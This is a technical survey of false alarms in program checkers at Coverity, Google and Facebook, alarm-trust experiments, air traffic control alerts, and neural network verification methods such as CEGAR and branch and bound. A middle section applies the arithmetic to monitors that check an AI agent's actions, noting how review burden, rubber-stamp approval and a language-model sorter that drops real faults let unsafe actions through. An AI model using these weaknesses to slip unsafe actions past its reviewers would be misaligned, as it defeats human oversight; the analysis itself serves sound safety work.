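The Airbus engineers investigated every Astrée alarm, because a real error could hide others behind it. Most programmers don't have to do this, and if a checker wastes their time, they stop reading its warnings, including the true ones. Coverity, Google and Facebook have all run checkers on very large amounts of code and described how they dealt with this problem. Their tools are mostly bug finders rather than conservative checks, and all three companies accept some missed faults in order to reduce false warnings. A conservative check can't miss faults, so it is harder to get its false warnings down to the levels these companies settled on.

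### Coverity: "false" often means "not understood"

In 2002 Coverity began selling a bug finder that had started as a research tool, and by the end of 2009 about 700 customers had licensed it. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) write in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* that false warnings easily cause problems once they exceed 30% of a tool's warnings. They aimed to keep the share below 20% in checkers they considered stable. Both figures come from experience with customers, not from an experiment.

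When more than 30% of warnings are false, people ignore the tool and miss the real bugs among the false ones. Users who distrust the tool then dismiss complicated reports of real bugs as false, which lowers their trust further. True warnings can start the same cycle if users don't understand them. When the tool reported writes past the end of an array, one programmer insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one element too far. The standard doesn't allow this, but after a heated argument he would only agree to disagree.

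Bessey and colleagues at first expected better technology to eliminate false positives, but this behaviour changed their minds. Coverity dropped some analyses because their reports were too hard to understand. For years it left out checks for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. The tool could find these errors fairly easily, but they were hard to explain to users. Coverity used its most sophisticated analysis to suppress false warnings instead, because users don't have to understand the reasoning behind a warning they never see.

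The order of the warnings mattered as well. If the first three or so were false, people tended to write off the whole tool.

Most customers ran the checker overnight and sorted the results later. Those with more than about 1,000 existing bugs often recorded them as a baseline and fixed only new ones. This was reasonable because changing code that has worked for years can break it. Customers also disliked surprises. At one company, programmers had fixed about half of 2,400 reported errors when an upgrade raised the count to 3,600, and their manager was furious. Coverity therefore tried to keep changes in the results below 5% per release, even though this ruled out many improvements to the analysis.

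### Google: a warning is false if nobody acts on it

Google calls a warning an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*). A correct warning therefore counts as false if nobody understands it, while a mistaken warning that prompts someone to make the code more readable does not.

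The limit depends on when the warning appears. Checks that run during code review, when a colleague reads a change before it enters the codebase, are allowed up to 10% effective false positives, but checks that stop the code from compiling must produce none. Sadowski and colleagues say one of them chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though they think it has suited developers and it matches the cutoff at other companies.

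By then, Google had made three failed attempts with a Java bug finder called FindBugs. In 2006 a team put the results of nightly runs on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of them and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the warnings were correct but not important enough to justify a fix. The third attempt delivered warnings at the right moment, as comments in code review, but Google still ended it in 2011, partly because effective false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

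Compiler errors worked better. Before switching on a new check, the team runs it over the whole codebase and sends out fixes for every existing case, so the check stops only new mistakes. In a survey, developers who had run into such an error considered 74% of the issues real problems, compared with 21% among developers who had instead received a fix for the same kind of problem in older code. Part of this gap exists because testing and review have usually caught the serious errors in code that has been in use for a while, and the ones that remain matter less.

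Google built a platform called Tricorder for code review, which gives every warning a "Please fix" and a "Not useful" button. If more than 10% of the clicks on an analyser's warnings are "Not useful", the Tricorder team turns the analyser off until its author improves it. In early 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times, or about 5% of the clicks. The true share of effective false positives may well be higher, because the clicks don't include warnings that developers ignored without pressing either button.

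The clicks can also show that a warning is badly worded. About once a week, someone complained that a check on a text-formatting function had miscounted the arguments. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only the placeholder `%s` and the people complaining had used others. The team rewrote the message to state this, and the complaints stopped.

### Facebook: from almost nothing fixed to 70%

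The most striking evidence about the timing of warnings comes from Facebook's bug finder Infer. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that the team first ran Infer every night on the company's Android code. They believed that fewer than 20% of its reports were false. They assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them, and got almost no response. When they had Infer post its reports as comments during code review, with the same analysis and the same level of false reports, developers fixed over 70% of them.

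Moving the warnings to code review changed which faults developers saw, as well as when they saw them. During review, Infer normally reports only problems that the new change introduces, while the nightly list had included old faults that somebody else might have caused. Developers gave both explanations, saying that it was tiring to switch from one problem to another and that the older issues often had little to do with their work. Facebook did not test the two separately, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from timing alone.

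Distefano and colleagues don't publish a false-positive rate, because people would have to judge every report while the code kept changing. Instead, they count how many reports lead to action and how many missed bugs are found in other ways. How many false warnings they tolerate also depends on the damage a bug could do. Developers fixed only about half of the problems reported by a checker for concurrency errors, but still valued it because such errors are hard to track down.

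People tolerate false alarms most when a tool is looking for security bugs. Zoncolan, which checks more than 100 million lines of Facebook's code for them, routes each alarm according to how reliable that category of alarm is. If the category is nearly always right, Zoncolan comments directly on the programmer's change. Less certain alarms go to a security engineer on call, and the rest go onto a master list that specialists search when they review a project. Over six months, this prevented 211 severe problems at code review and uncovered another 122 through the master list. People acted on about 80% of the reports. This arrangement would suit a conservative check better than a fixed limit, since it keeps the doubtful alarms without showing them to everyone.

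| | Coverity | Google | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated level | Under 20% for stable checkers | Under 10% at code review, none at compile time | Depends on severity, highest for security |
| What counts as false | Whatever users label false | Any warning that leads to no positive action | Tracks reports acted on instead |
| Share fixed | Not given | 16% of reviewed warnings on existing code | Near zero from a nightly list, over 70% at code review |

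### What developers say they would accept

Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, surveyed 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers and received 375 replies. They asked developers for the largest share of false warnings they would tolerate. Ninety percent would accept a share of 5%, 47% would accept 15%, and only 24% would accept 20%. They advise toolmakers to stay below 15 to 20%, which seems generous, since about half of the respondents would not accept even 15%.

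The developers were almost evenly divided on whether false alarms are worse than missed bugs. 49.3% preferred fewer false alarms even if the tool missed some bugs, while 50.7% preferred to find more bugs and deal with the false alarms. Most (57%) would accept a slower tool if it gave fewer false warnings.

False warnings were the third biggest complaint, behind unwanted checks that are on by default and badly written messages. Only 9% of respondents had used a checker and then stopped, mainly because team policy changed, they moved to another team or company, or they lacked a suitable tool. However, these answers describe preferences and memories, and people may tolerate more or fewer false warnings in practice than they expect.

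### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Psychologists who study alarms distinguish two kinds of trust, compliance (acting on an alarm when it sounds) and reliance (leaving the system alone while it is silent). On a simple view, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 scored trials the gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure, and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The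 detection score in the table measures how well students told failures from normal readings, and higher is better.

| Alarm | False alarms | Misses | Mean response time | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

The students with the false alarms did worse than those with no alarm. They still responded to 93% of the true alarms, so they were not simply ignoring the alarm. They seem to have checked the gauge each time before deciding, which would explain their slow responses. They also wrongly accepted about a third of the false alarms. The group whose alarm missed failures responded to every true alarm, as quickly as the group with the perfect alarm.

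False alarms also affected reliance. The group that got them steered worse than the group with the perfect alarm even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. Their data support this for the gauge task, but the difference between the two faulty alarms on the steering task was small enough to be due to chance.

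The experiment was also extreme, because the alarm had a false-alarm rate of 80% and sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so it gave the students very little information. Each group had only eight people. A missed failure had mild consequences, because the gauge stayed out of range for at least 18 seconds and the student could still catch it. If one miss causes a collision, the result could easily be reversed.

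A later experiment found no such loss of trust. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014), 60 students operated a simulated mine. They steered a drill on one screen and had to switch to another to see whether a cart was full. A tone announced full carts, and its false-alarm rate was between 3% and 15%, depending on the group. The students responded to about 97% of the tones, and the groups did not differ measurably in how often or how quickly they responded.

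Checking every tone made sense because people lost at most three units of ore for each second away from the drill, while a full cart was worth 100. Zuniga and colleagues suspected that this small loss explained their result and planned to increase it in further experiments. The two studies don't really contradict each other, since false alarms were much rarer in one and people could settle each at a glance, while in the other they were constant and each required some mental arithmetic.

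### The "cry wolf" effect in air traffic control

For decades, air traffic control systems have warned controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come too close, often unnecessarily. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of these conflict alerts were a nuisance at American centres that handle en route aircraft, as were 91% of low-altitude warnings at the same kind of centre. Another study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined.

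This looks like the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore true alarms after too many false ones. Some accident investigations have partly blamed it for collisions. But a controller may be right to ignore an alert, so Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, compared alerts with radar tracks to find out which alerts were true and what the controllers had done. Of 495 conflict alerts, 45% were false, with a range of 28% to 58% across centres.

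Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers there ignored more true alerts or responded later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, adds that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

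The result is good evidence that false alarms don't always make people ignore true ones, but it comes from a favourable setting. Controllers watch the same aircraft as the alert system and can often see a conflict developing themselves, so the alert is a backup. Someone reviewing a warning about unfamiliar code, or about one step in a long sequence of actions, usually lacks that independent view. The study also compared existing centres, which may have differed in traffic or training as well as in their alerts.

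It also doesn't cover much higher shares of false warnings. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a system in West African airspace over 11 months. Experts classified 313 of them as false and traced the cause to both misaligned position data and human factors. With only two true alerts in that time, a controller has little chance to learn that the alarm is ever worth heeding. The paper also warns that if other alarms use the same sound, controllers may come to disregard those too.

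### How the burden adds up

Suppose a check examines N actions, a share p of them is unsafe, and the check misses none of these. If it also flags a share f of the safe actions, the number of alarms is

N(p + (1 − p)f).

If 0.1% of an agent's 10,000 actions are unsafe, a check that catches every unsafe action and has a 2% false-alarm rate flags 10 unsafe actions and about 200 of the 9,990 safe ones. About 95% of these 210 alarms are false, and reviewing them all at five minutes each takes about 17.5 hours, more than two working days. With a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, there are about 30 alarms, two-thirds of them false, and the review takes about 2.5 hours.

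Even the better check has a far higher share of false alarms than the software companies tolerate. To meet Coverity's limit of one false alarm in five, a check with 10 true alarms could raise only two or three false ones, a false-alarm rate of about 0.025%. Google's limit of one in ten would allow about one, a rate of about 0.011%. A check with a false-alarm rate of 2% would meet Coverity's limit if about 7.4% of the actions were unsafe. Buggy code may contain that many real faults, but a well-behaved agent would take fewer unsafe actions, so a limit on the share of false alarms becomes harder to meet as the agent gets safer.

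The number of hours also depends on allowing five minutes per warning, which is probably less than the Klever reviewers needed. A glance may be enough for a simple warning, while an alarm about a driver can require hours of reading and a discussion with someone who knows the hardware. People who approve an AI agent's commands one at a time have the opposite problem, because clicking takes so little effort that they may stop checking the commands.

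### Ranking, grouping and suppression

The simplest way to save time is to show the most convincing alarms first. This follows from Coverity's experience with first impressions, and the Microsoft developers listed the lack of ranking among their complaints. But ranking shortens the work only if the reviewer stops before the end. In the example with 210 alarms, reading the top 50 takes a little over four hours. If two of the ten unsafe actions are ranked below those 50, the reviewer misses them as if the check had never flagged them, and the conservative check's guarantee no longer holds.

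Grouping works when many alarms share a cause. On the Airbus software, one directive removed 316 alarms. If the 200 false alarms in the example had 20 causes, and a tool sorted them correctly, a reviewer could judge one alarm from each group in 100 minutes. The risk is that the tool groups a real violation with false alarms that resemble it. At Facebook, a security engineer who finds a false alarm explains the mistake to Zoncolan's developers, who then try to make the analysis more precise. This takes longer than dismissing the alarm, but it can prevent many similar false alarms later.

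Suppression keeps people from reading the same alarm twice. In Christakis and Bird's survey, 46% of developers suppressed warnings in some way, and those who used code annotations mostly liked them. Coverity's tool carries a user's verdict over to later runs, even after the code is edited, and Klever does much the same with its expert marks. Both tools can preserve a mistaken verdict indefinitely. A baseline is less selective because it hides every old warning, whether or not anyone has judged it.

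When Google let engineers suppress FindBugs warnings through their own settings, colleagues on the same project saw different warnings. One engineer might fix a problem and another, who never saw the warning, might reintroduce it. Tricorder therefore lets engineers change settings only for a whole project.

### Letting a language model sort the alarms

A language model can read each alarm with the surrounding code and decide whether a person needs to see it, but it can also dismiss real faults. In the EVIDENT experiment on Android drivers, GPT-5.5 dismissed between 28% and 45% of the real bugs when it made the final decision. A model that did as badly on the 10,000 actions would dismiss three to five of the ten unsafe ones.

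EVIDENT itself, which leaves the decision to a conventional analyser, removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms and kept all 40 real bugs. At that rate, the 17.5 hours of review would shrink to between about seven and nine. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A sorter that loses 7% of real bugs would still keep all 40 about one time in twenty.

Both sets of figures come from drivers, so a sorter for another kind of alarm would need its own test. Its mistakes are hard to catch in use because so few of the alarms it discards are real faults. Suppose it discards 190 of the 210 alarms and four of those 190 are real faults. A reviewer who spends 100 minutes spot-checking 20 of the discarded alarms has only a 36% chance of finding any of the four.

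## ACAS Xu: checking a collision-avoidance network through a smaller one

Reviewing alarms takes so long because people have to work out whether each violation could really happen. If the system is a single neural network, the counterexample is just one input, so a computer can immediately run the network on it and check whether the output breaks the rule. False alarms of this kind rarely reach a person, but ruling them out one after another uses computing time, and some checks never finish.

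ACAS Xu, a common test case, is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. It takes five numbers that describe the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and passes them to one of 45 small networks. Each network has 300 neurons in six hidden layers and scores five pieces of advice: strong left, weak left, weak right, strong right, and "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

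One safety property requires the advice to be "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far away. To prove this, a verifier has to cover all the inputs together. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. An exact check may have to consider both possibilities for every neuron, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

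### Merging neurons so that the output can only rise

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, apply CEGAR by grouping neurons instead of states, which produces a smaller network. This network takes the same inputs as the real one, and its output is always at least as high. So if its output never exceeds a limit, the real network's output doesn't either.

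The ACAS Xu property involves five scores, but a few extra neurons turn it into a limit on one number. They subtract each of the other four scores from the "clear of conflict" score, replace negative differences with 0 and add up the results. The total is above 0 exactly when some other advice has a lower score than "clear of conflict".

Merging arbitrary neurons could lower the output, so the method first sorts them by whether their outgoing weights are all positive or all negative, and by whether raising their value raises or lowers the final output. If a neuron has mixed effects, the method replaces it with up to four copies, each keeping only the outgoing connections of one kind. The copies leave the network's output unchanged, but they can increase the number of hidden neurons from 300 to 1,200.

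The method can then merge any two neurons in the same layer that have the same kind of effect. If raising their values raises the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights on each incoming connection. Otherwise it takes the smaller. Its outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones. Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, or 24 hidden neurons in an ACAS Xu network.

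### A merge and a split in numbers

An example network has three hidden neurons and one input, x, which lies between 9 and 10. Its output must never exceed 200.

| Neuron | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3x |
| B | 4 | 2 | 8x |
| C | 5 | 1 | 5x |

The real output is 16x, which is at most 160, so the network satisfies the rule. All the weights are positive, so the method can merge all three neurons. The merged neuron has an incoming weight of 5, the largest of the three, and an outgoing weight of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The smaller network's output is therefore 30x.

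The verifier finds that x = 10 gives 300 and raises an alarm. Running the real network on the same input gives 160, so the counterexample is spurious and the method has to split a neuron off.

To choose which neuron to split off, Elboher and colleagues compare each original neuron with the merged one, multiplying the difference in incoming weight by the difference in value on the spurious input. For A, the weight is 1 instead of 5 and the value is 10 instead of 50, which gives 4 × 40 = 160. The result is 10 for B and 0 for C, so the method splits off A.

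A contributes 3x again. B and C stay merged, with an incoming weight of 5 and an outgoing weight of 3, and contribute 15x. The total of 18x is at most 180, which proves the rule with two hidden neurons instead of three. Splitting off B would have left a maximum of 280, and splitting off C a maximum of 250, so either would have caused another false alarm.

If the limit were 170, even the best split would not be enough. The next split would rebuild the original network, and the verifier would have checked three networks instead of one. The method always ends, because no counterexample is spurious once the network is fully rebuilt. For ACAS Xu, however, the rebuilt network includes all the copies. Going from 24 hidden neurons to 1,200 by splitting off one at a time takes 1,176 refinements, and the last network checked is four times as large as the one the engineers started with. The method saves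 the most work when a network obeys the rule by a wide margin, since a crude version is then good enough.

### How much time the smaller network saved

Elboher and colleagues tested the method with a verifier called Marabou, which they also ran directly on the original networks. They checked two ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query. They also ran 900 robustness queries to check whether a small change to an input can change the advice. The median times cover only the queries that both methods solved.

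| | Queries | Solved directly | Solved with merging | Median time, direct | Median time, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu properties | 90 | 35 (39%) | 58 (64%) | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| Robustness | 900 | 893 (99%) | 805 (89%) | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

On the ACAS Xu properties, merging cut the median time from almost 18 hours to 17 minutes and solved more queries. On the robustness queries, merging was typically hundreds of times faster, but it left 95 unresolved, compared with 7 for the direct check. Running both methods side by side would probably be better than relying on either alone.

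The "smaller" network was sometimes larger than the original. When the method solved a robustness query, the network had 104 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the original (including inputs and outputs), but for the ACAS Xu properties the average was 385. These larger networks were still much faster to check, presumably because many of the original neurons remained merged.

The researchers also tried starting from a less crude network, made by stopping the merging as soon as one of a set of sample inputs broke the rule. This should have prevented some false alarms, but to their surprise, merging as far as possible was almost always faster. It may need more refinements, but the early checks are so quick that these add little time.

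### Raising the limit along with the output

In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent spurious counterexamples by changing the rule as well as the network. Their method, CEGARETTE, calculates how much the merging must have added to the output and raises the limit by that amount.

In the example, the fully merged network's output is at least 270 and the real output is at most 160, so merging adds at least 110. The limit can therefore rise from 200 to 310. The merged output is at most 300, so the verifier proves the rule without a split.

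With two hours per query, CEGARETTE finished 851 of 900 robustness queries on ACAS Xu, and merging alone finished 397. The example suggests that this gain may come from bounding the output rather than from abstraction. To calculate the 110, the tool first had to establish that the real output is at most 160, which already proves that it is below 200.

The same is true of every proof that uses a raised limit. Let c be the original limit, l the lower bound on the smaller network's output and u the upper bound on the real network's output. The raised limit is c + l − u. If the smaller network's output never exceeds this limit, then neither does l, so l ≤ c + l − u and therefore u ≤ c. The bound on the real network was therefore enough for the proof without the smaller network.

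A raised limit can still help the verifier find real violations, because it encounters fewer spurious ones. But much of the gain may come simply from calculating good bounds. With the crudest of the three methods for calculating them, CEGARETTE finished 397 queries, the same number as merging alone. It finished 851 with a tighter method. Cohen and colleagues do not report a run that used only the bounds, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from them.

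CEGARETTE's advantage over merging alone also varied. Of the ACAS Xu queries that both methods finished, merging alone was faster on 272 and CEGARETTE on 115. On the deepest of three networks for recognising handwritten digits, CEGARETTE finished 529 queries and merging alone 595.

### Splitting cases instead of neurons

The leading verifiers now calculate bounds on the full network and, where the bounds are too loose, split the problem into cases. This method, called branch and bound, is also a form of refinement, but each split narrows the range of inputs or fixes the state of a neuron rather than adding neurons.

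Suppose x lies between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, so its own output is never above 1. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately finds that each can reach 1 and concludes that the network's output could reach 2. It therefore cannot prove a rule that limits the network's output to 1.5.

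Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes this. The second neuron is 0 when x is positive, and the first is 0 when x is negative. The output is at most 1 in both cases, and the two proofs together cover every input.

α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed mainly at the University of Illinois, can avoid some splits by using straight lines as bounds. In this example the first neuron is never above (1 + x)/2 and the second is never above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every x, which proves the rule without any split. The lines work because they preserve the relation between the neurons, much as Astrée's octagons do for variables in a program.

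Branch and bound adds detail only to the cases that still need it, and it never shrinks the network, so the network never has to be rebuilt. Its weakness is that each neuron that could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion. The Relusplitter benchmark makes verification harder by rewriting networks to have more such neurons while computing the same outputs. In the 2025 annual competition for network verifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the Relusplitter queries and the next best tool solved 35%.

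Another verifier, CORA from the Technical University of Munich, also narrows down the inputs that could still be unsafe. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, the output must not exceed 1.5, and the bounds show only that the output is at most 1 + x. Then only inputs above 0.5 could break the rule. The verifier can discard the others and calculate new bounds for the remaining region, which are usually tighter because the region is smaller. If no inputs remain, all the suspected counterexamples were false. Narrowing the region can remove infinitely many false counterexamples in one step, whereas replay rejects them one at a time.

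### What the 2025 and 2026 competitions left unresolved

The competition, VNN-COMP, includes 186 ACAS Xu queries covering ten properties. When researchers first checked these properties, the queries took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2025, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The tools proved 139 and found real counterexamples to the other 47. Powerful hardware probably explains part of the improvement, since two of the tools used a graphics processor and the third ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors. The check is now routine enough that a commercial toolbox includes it as a worked example, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

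The 2026 competition had 3,373 queries in its main track, on networks for tasks ranging from image recognition to aircraft control. The table shows results for the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier. The counts come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The second column of results includes alarms without a valid counterexample. The last column counts the remaining queries, including those a tool did not attempt.

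| Tool | Solved | Wrong or unsupported | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (93.8%) | 1 | 208 (6.2%) |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92.1%) | 0 | 265 (7.9%) |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79.4%) | 0 | 694 (20.6%) |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78.2%) | 94 | 642 (19.0%) |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46.0%) | 14 | 1,808 (53.6%) |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when it solved 2,575 of 2,699 queries (95.4%). All 124 that it left unresolved were about image networks. The two years used different sets of queries, so the lower share in 2026 does not mean that the tool got worse.

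Vibecheck's second place is remarkable because a team at Stony Brook University had an AI write the program over two months. They used Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8.

These percentages are a poor guide to the chance of verifying a new network. Some benchmarks leave out queries that a quick method can already prove, while others are easy enough for SuperSimple. The teams can also tune their tools to each benchmark. A broader test ran 10,000 queries on each of six image networks, which had been trained with the aim of making them provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN left 5% of all queries unresolved, and 14% of those on the hardest network.

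The scoring discourages guessing, as in SV-COMP, because a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A tool that reported every spurious counterexample from a crude abstraction would soon have a negative score.

### Replay and rounding

Running the network on a counterexample doesn't always settle whether the counterexample is real, because computers round numbers. In 2025 the organisers found that the same input could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They published two sets of results, one strict and one that allowed an error of 0.000001. On one image benchmark, allowing this error raised the number of wrong answers recorded for a tool called NNV from 0 to 19.

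For 2026 the organisers fixed the software used for the replay. If a counterexample missed the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool received full points, but the counterexample could not refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on numerical details. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, so if a proof has almost no margin, the network might still break the rule on a real computer.

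A benchmark called SoundnessBench tests for wrong proofs by hiding violations that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. All 50 of its queries in 2025 had a violation. α,β-CROWN, whose developers designed the benchmark, found all 50. But NeuralSAT reported that 12 of the properties held, and CORA reported that 18 did. These were probably wrong proofs, yet the strict scoring awarded points for them.

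The organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check. When a tool checks a merged network instead of the real one, the proof must show that the merged network obeys the limit and that its output is never below the real network's. Kaulen and colleagues cite research from 2025 on producing proofs for checks that use abstraction, but the competition did not yet require proofs in 2026.

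### One piece of advice is not a flight

Even if every check of the ACAS Xu networks gives a correct answer, each check covers only one piece of advice. A turn changes the positions of the aircraft, and so the next input. Suppose the advice alternated between weak left and weak right as another aircraft approached. Either turn might be reasonable alone, but together they could leave the aircraft on roughly its original course, and the rule about distant aircraft would not catch this.

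Replay confirmed that the 47 counterexamples from the 2025 competition are real for the networks, but the check does not establish whether any flight would produce those inputs. If none would, the alarm is false for the aircraft. Some verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, can handle recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next, but they still need a model of how the aircraft moves to determine whether a flight would produce the inputs.

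The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve includes the movement by combining the policy, the equations of motion and a safety certificate in a single network. The certificate is another trained network, which marks a set of states as safe. The verifier checks that the marked states satisfy the safety constraints and that the policy always leads from one marked state to another. If both hold, every state the policy reaches from a marked state is safe, by the same reasoning as for a loop invariant.

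In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cersyve queries, proving six and finding violations in the other six. The control tasks are small, with two to six state variables, and each proof depends on the accuracy of the equations of motion. Without a certificate, a checker has to follow the policy through its sequence of decisions.

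## Neural planning policies: false alarms caused by the policy's own decisions

Policy predicate abstraction checks a neural network's behaviour over a whole sequence of decisions. Marcel Vinzent, Jörg Hoffmann and colleagues at Saarland University developed it for planning tasks, where an agent chooses one action at a time from a short list to reach a goal, such as a certain arrangement of blocks. When Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) reviewed the field in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, most work on verifying networks still dealt with single decisions, as the ACAS Xu checks do.

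The method groups states by predicates, as SLAM does for C programs, and raises the same kind of false alarm. It also raises a new kind, in which the agent could carry out every action leading to the violation, but the network chooses a different action in the state the agent actually reaches.

### Keeping only the steps the network would choose

In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022), the model includes a step from one group of states, A, to another, B, only if there is a single state in A where the network chooses an action that is possible and leads into B. Ordinary predicate abstraction ignores the network's choice.

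Their example has two whole-number variables, x and y, between 0 and 5, and the predicate "x is at least y". One action lowers x by 1 and is possible whenever the predicate is true. Taking it at x = 1 and y = 1 makes the predicate false, so the ordinary model has a step from the "true" group to the "false" group. This step is possible only from states where x equals y. If the network never chooses the action in those states, the step is absent from the policy's model.

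Leaving out steps also reduces the number of groups to explore. In some of the 2022 tests, checking a task was faster with a network than without one, even though each query about the network is slow. Marabou, the verifier from the ACAS Xu experiments, handles these queries, but it treats the variables as continuous. If it returns a state with 6.5 packages, the tool runs the query again, once for at most 6 packages and once for at least 7.

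An alternative to policy predicate abstraction is to write a whole run as one formula and have a solver search for a violation. This formula needs a copy of the network for every step, while policy predicate abstraction needs one copy per solver query, however long the run is. On the six-block tasks, the single-formula approach had covered runs of only four to six steps when the 12-hour limit ran out.

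In 2022 the researchers still chose the predicates by hand, and the running time depended heavily on how many they chose. Too many predicates produced a huge number of groups, while too few made each group so large that the questions about the network took very long to answer. This is a problem for CEGAR, which begins with a coarse model, because the coarsest groups can be the slowest to check. In the ACAS Xu experiments, by contrast, the crudest network was quick to check.

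### An overloaded truck that never crosses

Suppose a truck is waiting at a bridge that can hold it with at most five packages on board. Its load and fuel are whole numbers from 0 to 9. The truck starts with 7 packages and between 4 and 9 units of fuel, and it can either cross or use no fuel and unload one package. The network crosses if the load is at most 5 or the fuel is at most 2, and otherwise it unloads. So the truck always unloads two packages and then crosses safely.

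Suppose the model tracks only whether the truck is waiting or on the bridge, and whether it is overloaded. The group "waiting and overloaded" includes a truck with 8 packages and 2 units of fuel. The network would send that truck across, so the model includes a step from this group to "on the bridge and overloaded", and the check raises an alarm.

A real truck might start with 7 packages and 6 units of fuel. It could physically drive onto the bridge, but the network has it unload instead, as it does from every other start state, so the alarm is false. The network would choose dangerously if fuel were low, but the truck always has enough. A proof would cover only these start states, so a truck that began with 2 units of fuel would need a new check.

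When an ordinary condition for a step, such as "x is at least y", causes a false alarm, the loop can add that condition to its predicates. "The network chooses to cross" can also be treated as a condition for the step, but for a real network it is a formula with an either-or for every neuron, which is far too complicated to use as a predicate. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) approximates it with predicates that compare one variable with a number.

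### Two ways to repair the model

Their refinement algorithm first checks the actions on the false path without considering the network. It uses Z3, a general-purpose solver, to determine whether these actions can be taken in order from any start state in the path's first group and end in a violation. If they can't, the alarm is false for the ordinary reason, and the algorithm adds the condition that failed.

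If the actions are possible, Z3 returns one concrete run. The algorithm then runs the network on each state in that run, and this takes almost no time. If the network selects the listed action every time, the violation is real. Otherwise, the algorithm stops at the first state where the network selects a different action, and it repairs the model there.

One repair, called concretization exclusion, separates that state from all others. For the truck with 7 packages and 6 units of fuel, it adds four predicates: load at most 6, load at least 8, fuel at most 5 and fuel at least 7. The state now has a group to itself, and it can no longer cross in the model. But the start states with 4 or 5 units of fuel still share a group with trucks that have 7 packages and 2 units or less. Removing the resulting false alarms takes one or two more rounds, depending on which run Z3 returns.

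The other repair, witness splitting, also uses the witness, which is the state that put the step into the model. Here the witness is the truck with 8 packages and 2 units of fuel. The algorithm adds one predicate for each variable that differs between the two states, in this case "load below 8" and "fuel above 2". All the start states meet both conditions, and no truck that meets them crosses while overloaded, so the algorithm completes the proof in a single round.

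That was partly luck. If Marabou had returned a witness with 8 packages and no fuel, the new predicates would have been "load below 8" and "fuel above 0". The start states would still have shared a group with states where a truck has 1 or 2 units of fuel, and the loop would have needed one or two more rounds.

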